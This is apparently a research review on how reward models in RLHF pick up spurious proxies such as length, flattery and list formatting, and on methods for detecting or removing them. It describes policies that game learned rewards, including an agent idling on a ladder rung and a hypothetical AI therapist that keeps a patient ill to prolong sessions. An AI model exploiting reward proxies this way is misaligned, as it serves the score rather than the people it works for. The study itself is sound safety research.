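
Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compare predictions instead of gradients. Their method, DivDis, needs a second set of examples, without labels, in which the proxy and the intended feature come apart. If the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, the unlabelled ones should include cows in deserts. One network with several output heads then minimises

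classification losses + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × label imbalance

The classification losses use the labelled data, and the other two terms use the unlabelled data. Mutual information is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about another's. Lee, Yao and Finn chose to make the heads' predictions independent rather than opposite because a head that always contradicted the first would still rely on the same feature. The last term prevents a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

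They tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds, after removing every training image in which the background did not match the bird. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models and 33.4% for their implementation of the gradient penalty, also with two models. The gradient penalty needed dozens of classifiers on the collages, so two may be too few for it.

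In D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, the models train one after another. The first trains normally. The second minimises its classification loss plus, for each unlabelled example,

−α log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same class, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the models confidently disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, if two features predict the label equally well and the first model uses one of them, the second model will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled data that contain the combinations of features missing from the training data.

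Their clearest result came from coloured digits, where colour and shape both identified the digit in training but colour was random in the test. Accuracy rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On a dataset of household objects in different visual styles, where nobody had deliberately added a proxy, accuracy barely changed, from 50.4% to 51.1%.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much both methods depend on the unlabelled data. They used Shah and colleagues' images of digits joined to vehicles and varied how often the two matched in the unlabelled set. D-BAT worked best when the digit was always misleading there, and DivDis when it was right half the time. At other match rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. This is because D-BAT pushes the second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled image,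 while DivDis pushes it to agree about half the time. A developer cannot measure how often the proxy is right without labelling some of the data.

Results also depended on the pretrained network. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. Adding more models did not close the gap. On the bird photographs, D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1% whether it trained two models or five, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for N unlabelled examples, there can be 2N − 1 classifiers that do no better than chance, even though any two of them agree on at most half the examples. Training models to disagree can rule out a feature, but the pretrained network's biases largely determine which feature they use instead.

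### Joining the features of several networks

A second head cannot use a feature that the network beneath it has discarded. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue that training tends to discard a feature when other features already carry the same information about the training labels. In one experiment, mild weight decay raised a network's accuracy on ten classes of images from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze the network and fitted a new output layer for 100 other classes, accuracy was 29.2% if the network had been trained with weight decay and 49.7% if it had been trained without it.

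Their remedy is to train several networks that differ only in their random seed, freeze them, concatenate their final hidden states, and train one new linear layer on the result. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, the photographs the networks were trained on, and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs used to train only the last layer.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
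|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Four standard networks trained as one | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

The widest single network did slightly better than the ten joined networks on ImageNet but 11 points worse on iNaturalist, so the separate runs had learned different features that mattered little for the original task. When the component networks were trained together as one, the combined network relied mostly on one of them, much as learning one feature can keep a network from learning another.

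Training the joined network as a whole lost the benefit. Zhang and Bottou kept it by fine-tuning each network separately on the new task, joining them and then fitting the output layer. A developer who joined several language models and trained them together as one reward model would probably lose the benefit too.

Adding features does not help if the new scoring layer learns from the same ambiguous pairs. Suppose two networks both represent length with a difference of 3, and only one represents quality, with a difference of 1. Joining their features gives differences of (3, 3, 1). If training starts from zero weights, length supplies 18/19 of the margin, or 95%, compared with 90% for the second network alone. Joining makes the problem slightly worse because both networks represent length. On iNaturalist, the new layer learned which features to use from labels for the new task. A reward model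 would need preference pairs that provide the same information.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) introduces Bonsai, an algorithm for building a varied representation. Bonsai first trains a model and splits the training examples by whether that model classifies them correctly. It then trains a new model to minimise the larger of its losses on the two groups, which forces the new model to learn features the first one lacked. After one or more such rounds, a final network learns to reproduce each earlier model's predictions through a separate linear head. Its hidden layers become the starting point for further training.

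On tumour images from a hospital not used in training, ordinary training reached 66.6% starting from a standard initialisation, 76.5% from 20 joined networks, and 78.2% from Bonsai with two discovery rounds. Looking for different features therefore did as well as joining 20 randomly started networks, and it took far fewer models.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou also show that further training can undo a good initialisation. On Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does, they gave a network weights that already used shape alone. They then continued training with six methods designed to resist proxies, each at its strongest setting. Test accuracy fell as the networks began to rely on colour. Bonsai makes shape easy to use, but something in the objective must still favour it. A method designed to equalise performance on both training sets reached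 53.1% test accuracy from a random start and 70.3% from a Bonsai start, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on shape alone.

Morwani and colleagues apply a related idea to the inputs. They find the directions in the data that one network uses, remove them, and train the next network on what remains. The resulting ensembles were more robust to random noise in the images, which is an easier test than robustness to a misleading proxy.

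### A second reward head that must disagree

These methods also apply to preference pairs if each prediction is the probability that the first answer in a pair is better. In the worked example, a first reward head trained to a margin of 5 has weights of 1.5 on length and 0.5 on quality. A developer then collects unlabelled pairs of answers and trains a second head on the labelled pairs, with a D-BAT penalty on the unlabelled ones.

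Suppose that in each unlabelled pair one answer is 3 units shorter and 1 unit better. The first head gives the shorter answer a margin of −4, or a 1.8% chance of winning. The penalty (with α = 1) is 3.34 if the second head also gives the shorter answer a 1.8% chance, and 0.04 if it gives that answer a 98.2% chance. The unlabelled pairs therefore still provide a gradient when the loss on the labelled pairs is close to zero, which is how the method counters starvation.

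If training stops when the second head has a margin of 5 on the labelled pairs and 4 on the unlabelled ones, its weights on length (a) and quality (b) satisfy 3a + b = 5 and −3a + b = 4. The solution is a ≈ 0.17 and b = 4.5, so the second head now relies mainly on quality, without any additional labelled pairs.

The result depends on the unlabelled pairs. The next table shows results under three assumptions: the first head stays fixed, D-BAT stops when the second head's margin is equal and opposite to the first's, and DivDis makes the two heads' predictions independent.

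| Unlabelled pairs | D-BAT: weights on length and quality | DivDis: weights on length and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is 1 unit worse | 0.17 and 4.5 | 0.83 and 2.5 |
| Answers are equally good but differ in length | −1.5 and 9.5 | 0 and 5 |

With the first kind of pair, D-BAT's head ranks the reversed pair correctly, while DivDis's head gives it a margin of zero. With the second kind, DivDis's head ignores length, but D-BAT's head penalises it, and would give a higher score to an answer that is 0.4 units worse but 3 units shorter. This pattern matches what Benoit and colleagues found with images.

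A second proxy can also replace the first. Suppose preferred answers are 3 units longer, have 2 units more list formatting and are 1 unit higher in quality, and that only length is reversed in the unlabelled pairs. Both kinds of pair then push the weights on lists and quality in the ratio 2 to 1. Because the answers also differ twice as much in lists as in quality, lists contribute four times as much to the margin. The developer would need a third head, and unlabelled pairs in which lists and quality conflict. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou make this criticism of methods that look for the second-easiest feature, which they say succeed on benchmarks where that feature happens to be the right one.

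The second head could also learn to recognise the unlabelled answers. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. If a newer language model wrote the unlabelled answers, the second head could detect that model's style and reverse the first head's ranking only on those answers. Using the same models to write both sets would reduce this risk.

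### Reward models with several heads

Few published reward models use these methods. Recent work uses their multi-head design, but mostly to represent differences between people or to measure uncertainty.

The nearest application is HyRe, which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) present in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. It puts 100 heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding only 550,000 parameters. Each head's output includes that of a fixed, randomly initialised network, which helps keep the heads different during training. The loss doesn't penalise agreement between heads, and Lee, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the heads could collapse into one solution. After training, HyRe uses a few labelled pairs from a new user or task to weight the heads.

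Other projects have different aims. *ActiveUltraFeedback* adds a penalty that keeps its reward heads from collapsing, because it uses their disagreement to choose which pairs to label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models so that together they reproduce how people's votes split. The models rank answers differently, but the differences are meant to represent legitimate tastes. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) derives several heads from a fixed network by finding separate directions of variation, to serve people with different preferences.

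*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes a way to find answers on which existing preference models disagree, instead of training the models to disagree. One language model writes an answer, and a second writes an alternative to make an ensemble of preference models disagree as much as possible. The first model learns to write answers that make this difficult, so the second cannot keep exploiting one weakness. In small experiments with a simulated judge, the two models produced more pairs that the ensemble ranked wrongly. Formenti and colleagues propose such pairs as candidates for human labelling, but they could also supply the unlabelled data for D-BAT or DivDis.

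None of these projects trains one head that relies on length and another that must disagree with it, then tests both on padded answers. Most of the evidence that forced disagreement can remove a known proxy still comes from work on images.

### Choosing among the heads

When two heads fit the training pairs equally well, choosing between them requires other information. Teney and colleagues report results for the classifier that does best on the test data, which assumes a perfect choice. Lee, Yao and Finn request labels for the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. This needs few labels, because choosing between two trained heads takes much less information than learning a new feature. With four labels, their method did better on the bird photographs than two methods that trained on 128 labelled examples.

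Preference labels are noisier than labels on bird images. Suppose two reward heads disagree on every new pair and labellers identify the better answer 75% of the time. Choosing the head that agrees with most of the labels gives the right head 75% of the time with one label, 90% with five and 98% with fifteen. But if labellers prefer the longer, worse answer in 55% of these pairs, extra labels make the wrong choice more likely. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. A developer could test each head on short correct solutions paired with long wrong ones, then use the chosen head on questions that nobody can check. This assumes that a head that rewards correctness in arithmetic, for example, also does so elsewhere.

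HyRe keeps all the heads but weights each in proportion to exp(−number of errors) on the new labels. If one of two heads is right on all five labelled pairs and the other on none, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. If the first is right on four pairs and the other on one, the first gets 95%. Counting errors limits the damage from a wrong label, whereas a loss without an upper limit could reduce a good head's weight to almost zero after one confident mistake.

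Reweighting can only use what the heads have learned. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested a general reward model on preferences about harmlessness. With its heads weighted equally, the model's accuracy was 50.9%. Some heads fit these preferences better than others, and reweighting them with HyRe raised accuracy to 57.7%. A model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%.

### When every head is a proxy

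A more serious objection is that the heads may use different features without any of them scoring correctness. For example, one might score length, another confident tone and a third list formatting. A long, confident, wrong list would then get a high score from all three. Taking the minimum of the scores does not help, since the policy can raise them all at once. Choosing one head makes the policy's task easier, because it then has only one score to raise. Training on labels with systematic mistakes may even favour such heads.

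One reply, from debates about agents with many imperfect motives, does not apply to reward models. It holds that people can pursue a mixture of partial goals without seeking out situations in which all of them fail, because people use these goals to guide their own search for plans, and nobody else is optimising against them. Training a policy against a reward model is a search for outputs that score highly, so it can find outputs on which all the model's features fail.

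A reward model only has to withstand the answers that a policy reaches under limited optimisation, not every possible answer. Suppose each of n heads scores quality plus a different proxy, and that quality and all the proxies vary independently and equally in the starting policy's answers. A policy trained against the average score with a KL penalty then shifts quality n times as far as each proxy, because every head rewards quality and only one rewards any given proxy. Quality therefore accounts for half the increase in score with one head and 80% with four.

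This reply assumes that every head tracks quality to some extent. Forcing the heads to disagree can break that assumption, as when the gradient penalty produced weights of 2 and −1 on quality. More importantly, a proxy that all the heads reward moves as far as quality does, however many heads there are. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a proxy in lists, which a policy learned to write despite the variety in their ensembles.

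Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that searching for disagreement between heads can miss errors that all the heads share, so a developer would also have to label some of the policy's answers that every head scores highly.

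## When a proxy cannot be separated from the intended feature

A developer choosing between reward heads, or between starting points, needs evidence about which one scores what people want. Preference pairs can fail to provide this evidence in four ways. The proxy may match the intended feature on every pair, the labellers may reward the proxy itself, or the proxy may contribute to an answer's quality. Several proxies may also be correlated, so that removing one increases another. Each problem requires different extra information.

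### A proxy that matches the intended feature on every pair

In the arithmetic example, the reward function that scores only correctness and the one that scores only length both give every pair a margin of 2. Each gives the human choice a probability of 0.881, so n pairs have a likelihood of 0.881ⁿ under either. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under correctness / likelihood under length)

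The likelihood ratio is 1 after ten pairs and still 1 after ten million. The data never change the odds.

The starting weights act as the prior. If a hundred initialisations produced sixty reward models that score responses by length and forty that score them by correctness, those proportions would reflect what the pretrained networks and the training procedure favour. A developer may have good reason to trust that prior, for instance because the language model represents correctness unusually well, but both that reason and any test of it must come from outside the preference pairs.

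A few comparisons in which correctness and length predict different choices are enough to tell the two apart. In the earlier example, people prefer the correct 50-word answer to the wrong 350-word one. The correctness function gives that choice a probability of 0.881 and the length function gives it 0.047, a ratio of 18.6. If the prior favoured length by 10 to 1, one such pair would move the odds to 1.9 to 1 in favour of correctness, and two would move them to 35 to 1.

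Some ambiguity remains even in varied data. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores doesn't affect the policy, but the scale of the scores does. As *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, multiplying a reward by c has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can produce different policies. The fitted scale depends on how consistent the labellers are. If they choose the better of two answers 95% of the time, the fitted margin is 2.94, compared with 1.10 if they choose it 75% of the time. Using the more consistent labels therefore has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by 2.7.

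### Labellers who reward the proxy

Suppose labellers value flattery as much as half a unit of quality. When two answers are equally good and only one flatters, they choose the flattering one 62% of the time. On such pairs, a reward model that ignores flattery predicts 50% and has an average loss of 0.693, while one that values flattery at half a unit has an average loss of 0.663. Over 1,000 pairs, this difference makes the observed choices more than ten trillion times as likely under the second model. The data therefore favour the wrong reward function, and a model initialised to ignore flattery would still learn to reward it, only later.

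*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents this problem in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. One arrow runs from the spurious factor to the human label, bypassing the true reward. Collecting more labels from the same people does not remove that influence, and neither does having them judge edited or tied pairs.

The remedy is evidence about quality that flattery cannot influence, such as an answer key or a fact-checker. For some questions no agreed standard exists, so someone has to decide whose judgement the reward model should follow. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers using a shared rubric. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. According to interviews, the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so more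 careful rating would not have removed them.

### A proxy that is partly a cause of quality

Extra words can pad an answer or complete it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. They propose an adaptive correction.

Suppose half the prompts ask for a single fact, where extra words add nothing, and half ask for an explanation, where each extra hundred words adds 1 unit of quality. A linear reward model with one length weight for all prompts would learn a weight of about 0.5 per hundred words. On a factual prompt, it would give an answer 2 extra points for 400 words of padding. On an explanatory prompt, a complete 600-word answer is worth 4 units more than a partial 200-word one, but the model would add only 2 points for the extra length.

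Setting the length weight to zero corrects the scores on factual prompts, but the complete explanation then scores no higher than the partial one unless the model detects completeness through some other feature. The errors now occur on prompts that need long answers, so average accuracy could rise or fall depending on how common those prompts are. A weight that varies with the prompt would correct the scores on both kinds of prompt, but learning it requires pairs of both kinds and a network that can distinguish them.

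Bu and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues each tested length-balanced training data, and *Reward Bias Substitution* interprets their results as consistent with overcorrection. Growth in another bias could also explain a fall in quality, but neither paper measured whether this had happened.

A developer can test for overcorrection by subtracting different fractions of the length term, training a policy with each one and measuring its true quality. If some partial correction does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction does worse than no correction, the length term contained useful information, and rescaling it will not help.

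### Means mistaken for ends

People also choose things for their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

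The standard method of learning rewards from behaviour assumes that people compare two sequences of events by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues analyse what happens if people also count the rewards they expect afterwards. They prove that when each comparison covers a single step from the same situation, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant, even with unlimited data. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and long-run value.

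This matters most when an agent can repeat a means to its goal but can rarely reach the goal itself. Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent must pass through the instrumental state to reach the goal, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, with one step each in the instrumental and goal states. The best policy then earns an average of 0.099 per step. If the learned reward for the instrumental state is 5 instead of −1, the full cycle earns an average learned reward of 0.105 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest possible.

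Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stopped at the top rung. The learned reward was high there, and the agent could stay indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for compulsive handwashing, whose reward model learned from comparisons of professional transcripts. The therapist might keep persuading a patient to abstain from washing for a minute, because curing the patient would end the sessions and the reward.

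Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight confusion applies only to their three-state example. A reward model that scores one finished answer also gives a policy less opportunity to repeat a rewarded step, although the policy could still fill the answer with steps that usually precede a correct result. Modelling the choices as a mixture of present reward and expected value would address the cause, but Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a small remaining error is enough to cause the failure.

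### Removing one proxy can increase another

Lamparth and colleagues, who wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, study corrections that target one feature. In the simplest version, a developer collects a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution, and fits a linear regression of the reward on several named features. Subtracting the length term gives

corrected reward = reward − g × length

where g is the regression coefficient on length. On the audit answers, the corrected reward has a length coefficient of exactly zero. The policy, however, writes different answers, on which the features may have different relationships.

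Suppose length and confident tone are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Removing a weight of a on length changes the average confidence of the optimised policy by

−ρ × a / β

If longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.5, then rewarding length also lowers confidence. With a = 1 and β = 1, removing the length reward raises confidence by half a standard deviation. The reward model's weight on confidence does not change, so comparing that weight before and after the correction would not reveal the increase.

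Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the true quality of the policies trained with and without it, as well as the average level of every spurious feature other than the one corrected.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
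| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Reward bias substitution therefore means that a correction increases or decreases another spurious feature without improving true quality. For example, a length correction that also made answers less flattering, but no better, would count as substitution in the table, although few developers would object to less flattery.

The category can also depend on whether people or a language model judged the audit answers. A correction fitted to one set of answers may have a different coefficient from a correction fitted to the other, and the two may lead to different outcomes.

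### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the score can use the true reward of every audit answer.

Their proof varies only the starting policy, keeping the reward model, the correction and the audit answers fixed. The true reward is quality. The reward model scores length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit answers, but length is correlated with one or both of the others in the starting policy's answers. The table follows the same argument as the original proof, but uses β = 1 and reverses the sign of one correlation, so that confidence rises where the original's second spurious feature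 falls.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The scores on the audit answers are the same in all four rows because those answers have not changed. Adding more features or test pairs to the audit would not help.

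The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how often they occur. It depends on the audit answers differing from the starting policy's answers. If the audit answers came from the starting policy and β were known, a developer could weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do, but this works only when optimisation changes the policy slightly. If optimisation shifts a normally distributed feature by 3 standard deviations, 10,000 weighted answers are about as informative as one answer from the optimised policy.

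Ranking accuracy also ignores the scale of the scores, which a correction can change. Benchmark rankings can mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

To see whether substitution occurs in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every hundred tokens in an answer and compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds for each value.

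| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

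The length penalty may have raised confidence by discouraging hedging, which takes words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower. However, the rise in confidence was small, and the 15-point fall in accuracy may have a separate cause. A model that writes less may have less room to recall and check facts, in which case the penalty removed words that contributed to quality. Either way, the results fit the definition of harmful substitution, which doesn't require the change in confidence to cause the loss of accuracy.

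Correlation between features does not always lead to substitution. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and prompt. In the training experiment, the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change significantly, even though this correlation suggests that a length penalty might increase such agreement.

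Published corrections can also look better in an audit than in use. One method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, from 0.316 to 0.037. This pooled figure did not show several other changes. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of which were larger in size than before the correction. On school arithmetic, all five models ended up with positive within-prompt correlations, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

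Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-tests. One of those two, the probe correction of Fein and colleagues, still improved quality for four of the five reward models tested. Another twelve papers reported better quality from the optimised policy but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the policy's quality changed. None measured the policy's confidence. The survey shows only that the published evidence cannot rule out substitution, not that these corrections failed.

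### Interventions and different environments

Counterfactual pairs are the most direct way to separate a proxy from an intended feature. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) uses them to separate content quality from verbosity. As the Bayesian example showed, a few such pairs can outweigh a strong prior. The main difficulty is changing one feature without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues remark that it is very hard to write the 50-word version of a 100-word answer, because cutting words usually cuts content too.

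A cheaper option is to use data from several environments, such as different groups of labellers or different sources of answers, in which the proxy has a different relationship with quality. Suppose correct answers are 200 words longer than wrong ones in one dataset and 100 words longer in another, and people choose the correct answer 88% of the time in both. If c is the reward for correctness and l the reward per hundred words, the margins require

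c + 2l = 2 and c + l = 2

The only solution is c = 2 and l = 0. Neither dataset could have established this alone.

The conclusion depends on people's standards being the same in both datasets. If they chose the correct answer only 82% of the time in the second dataset, the same equations would give c = 1 and l = 0.5. People might value length itself, or the correct answers in the first dataset might have been better in some unmeasured way.

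Real sources of labels differ in what they favour. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the rule "prefer neutrality to information" matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 40.8% in another. A method that kept only preferences that were stable across datasets would discard this one, although some users may sincerely hold it. Such methods also usually need records of which examples contain the proxy. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that these records are hard to obtain for preference data.

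### Invariances that someone must name

Ye and colleagues propose a method called PRISM, which builds in the assumption that certain features should not affect the reward. A developer lists the features and supplies a way to measure each, which can be as simple as a word count or as elaborate as a language-model judge. The training loss is

−log σ( margin − λ₁K ) + λ₂R

K measures how similar the two answers are on the listed features, from 0 for very different to 1 for identical. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each listed feature across a batch of answers. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms.

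The first term makes the model learn more from pairs that the proxies cannot explain. With λ₁ = 1 and a margin of 2, the error signal is 0.27 for a pair with identical proxy features and 0.12 for a pair with very different ones. In the arithmetic data, every pair has the same 200-word gap, so K is also the same. The term then pushes every margin slightly higher and doesn't separate length from correctness.

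The second term can separate the proxy from the intended feature only by assuming that the reward should be uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose correctness and length have a correlation of 0.5 across a batch. A reward that scores only correctness then has a correlation of 0.5 with length, so its penalty is 0.25λ₂. If both features are scaled to variance 1, giving length a weight of −0.5 removes the penalty. The term can therefore push a good reward model towards penalising length.

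PRISM's theory treats changes to a proxy as a mathematical group, which requires every change to have an inverse. Adding filler meets this requirement because the filler can be deleted, but cutting content from a complete explanation does not, because the missing content cannot be recovered from the shorter version. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier reward models on several preference datasets that differ from the training data, so the method may work well when the listed features are irrelevant, but it cannot establish that they are irrelevant.

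### What causal reward models assume

Several recent methods for training reward models to ignore a proxy are based on causal theory. Wang and colleagues require that the score stay the same if the spurious factor were changed and everything it does not affect were held fixed. Testing this directly would need edited answers, so they enforce one of its consequences, that the score is independent of the proxy. They group answers by the proxy, for example into length bands, and penalise differences in score distribution between the groups. They acknowledge that this independence is only a necessary condition, so a reward model can satisfy it and still respond to the proxy.

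They tested two versions on a dataset of 1,727 examples. In 80% of the examples, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right.", and in the rest the rejected answer did. The unconditional version compares the scores of all answers with and without the phrase, while the conditional version does so separately among preferred and rejected answers. After training a policy with each reward model, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional version and 19.78% with the conditional one. The user's suggestion was correct in these prompts, so the experiment measures how strongly the policy favours the phrase, not whether it would endorse a mistake.

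The appropriate version depends on where the correlation comes from. In this dataset, a reward that gives 1 point to preferred answers and 0 to rejected ones averages 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on answers without it. The unconditional penalty would apply to that reward, even though the reward doesn't use the phrase. The conditional penalty would not, because within both the preferred and the rejected group, the average reward is the same with or without the phrase.

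The opposite holds if flattery influences the labels but is unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all answers are good and, independently, half are flattering. Labellers compare two answers, give each a point for each property, and choose the one with the higher total, breaking ties at random. Among the chosen answers, 64% of the flattering ones are good, compared with 80% of the others, because flattery helped some bad answers win. A reward that scores only quality violates the conditional requirement and satisfies the unconditional one. If flattery both accompanies quality and influences the labels, neither requirement is generally correct. The developer has to know which situation applies, and may not be able to tell from the preference pairs.

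Ng and colleagues go further, claiming that under stated conditions their method recovers all the information in the non-spurious features and none from the spurious ones. One of their theorems assumes that a measurement of the proxy, such as length, is available, that the text determines all the underlying features, and that the distribution of the spurious features changes enough as the proxy varies.

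The theorem's main limitation for reward models is its definition of "non-spurious", which covers only features that are statistically independent of the measured proxy. If correct answers tend to be longer, correctness is statistically dependent on length and therefore counts as spurious. The theorem can then hold even if the recovered features leave out correctness. The guarantee is useful when the proxy is unrelated to quality across the answers, but developers worry about proxies mostly because they correlate with quality.

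Their other theorem relies on differences between labellers and does not require measuring the proxy. It sets conditions on which features labellers share, and it requires at least as many independent patterns of weights as there are underlying features. With 50 features, 49 kinds of labeller would not be enough. The answers must also vary in every direction. If length and quality always rise together in a fixed ratio, the answers lie along a line in those two features and this condition fails, so the theorem does not apply to a perfectly matched proxy.

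*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a method meant to avoid naming proxies. The network splits its representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A second scoring head predicts preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the network to make these predictions fail. Another training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, and a penalty limits how much information the causal part holds.

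This procedure identifies what predicts the labels, which may not be what causes quality. If length predicts preference, the second head can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. Because training also has to preserve information, length then tends to move into the causal part. The limit on information works to keep length out of the causal part if it adds nothing to the prediction. But when length and correctness are interchangeable as predictors, the limit favours whichever takes less information to represent, which could easily be length. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and flattery in tests on mathematics and dialogue, which is evidence that the method can help on real data. However, they justify the method by the design of its training objective and do not prove that the causal part contains only intended features.

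Adding data can make a causal assumption true by design. RRM trains on answers borrowed from other prompts and labels each one as worse than an answer written for the current prompt. Lamparth and colleagues explain that RRM's guarantee holds under this labelling rule and an assumed causal graph. The rule is reasonable for most prompts, but it fails when a generic answer, such as a polite refusal, would suit both prompts.

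### Testing on the policy's own answers

A developer can also run the optimisation and examine the results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the outcomes in their classification once they know how the correction changed true quality and the average of each spurious feature in the policy's answers. This follows almost directly, since those quantities define the outcomes. In practice, developers should measure them.

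They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then report quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user, and how much the correction changed the spread of the scores. Best-of-n needs no further training, so it takes less computation than pretraining several language models for an ensemble.

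True quality is harder to measure. Answers to arithmetic or factual questions can be checked against an answer key. On open-ended questions, someone has to judge the policy's answers, and a judge who likes flattery will report that a flattering policy has improved. A language model judge can have the same problem if its instructions or training resemble those used to produce the reward.

The test is also limited to the listed features. A developer who tracks average length, confidence and agreement can rule out large changes in those averages, but would not notice if the policy started to mention goblins. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as longer answers to simple questions and shorter answers to difficult ones.
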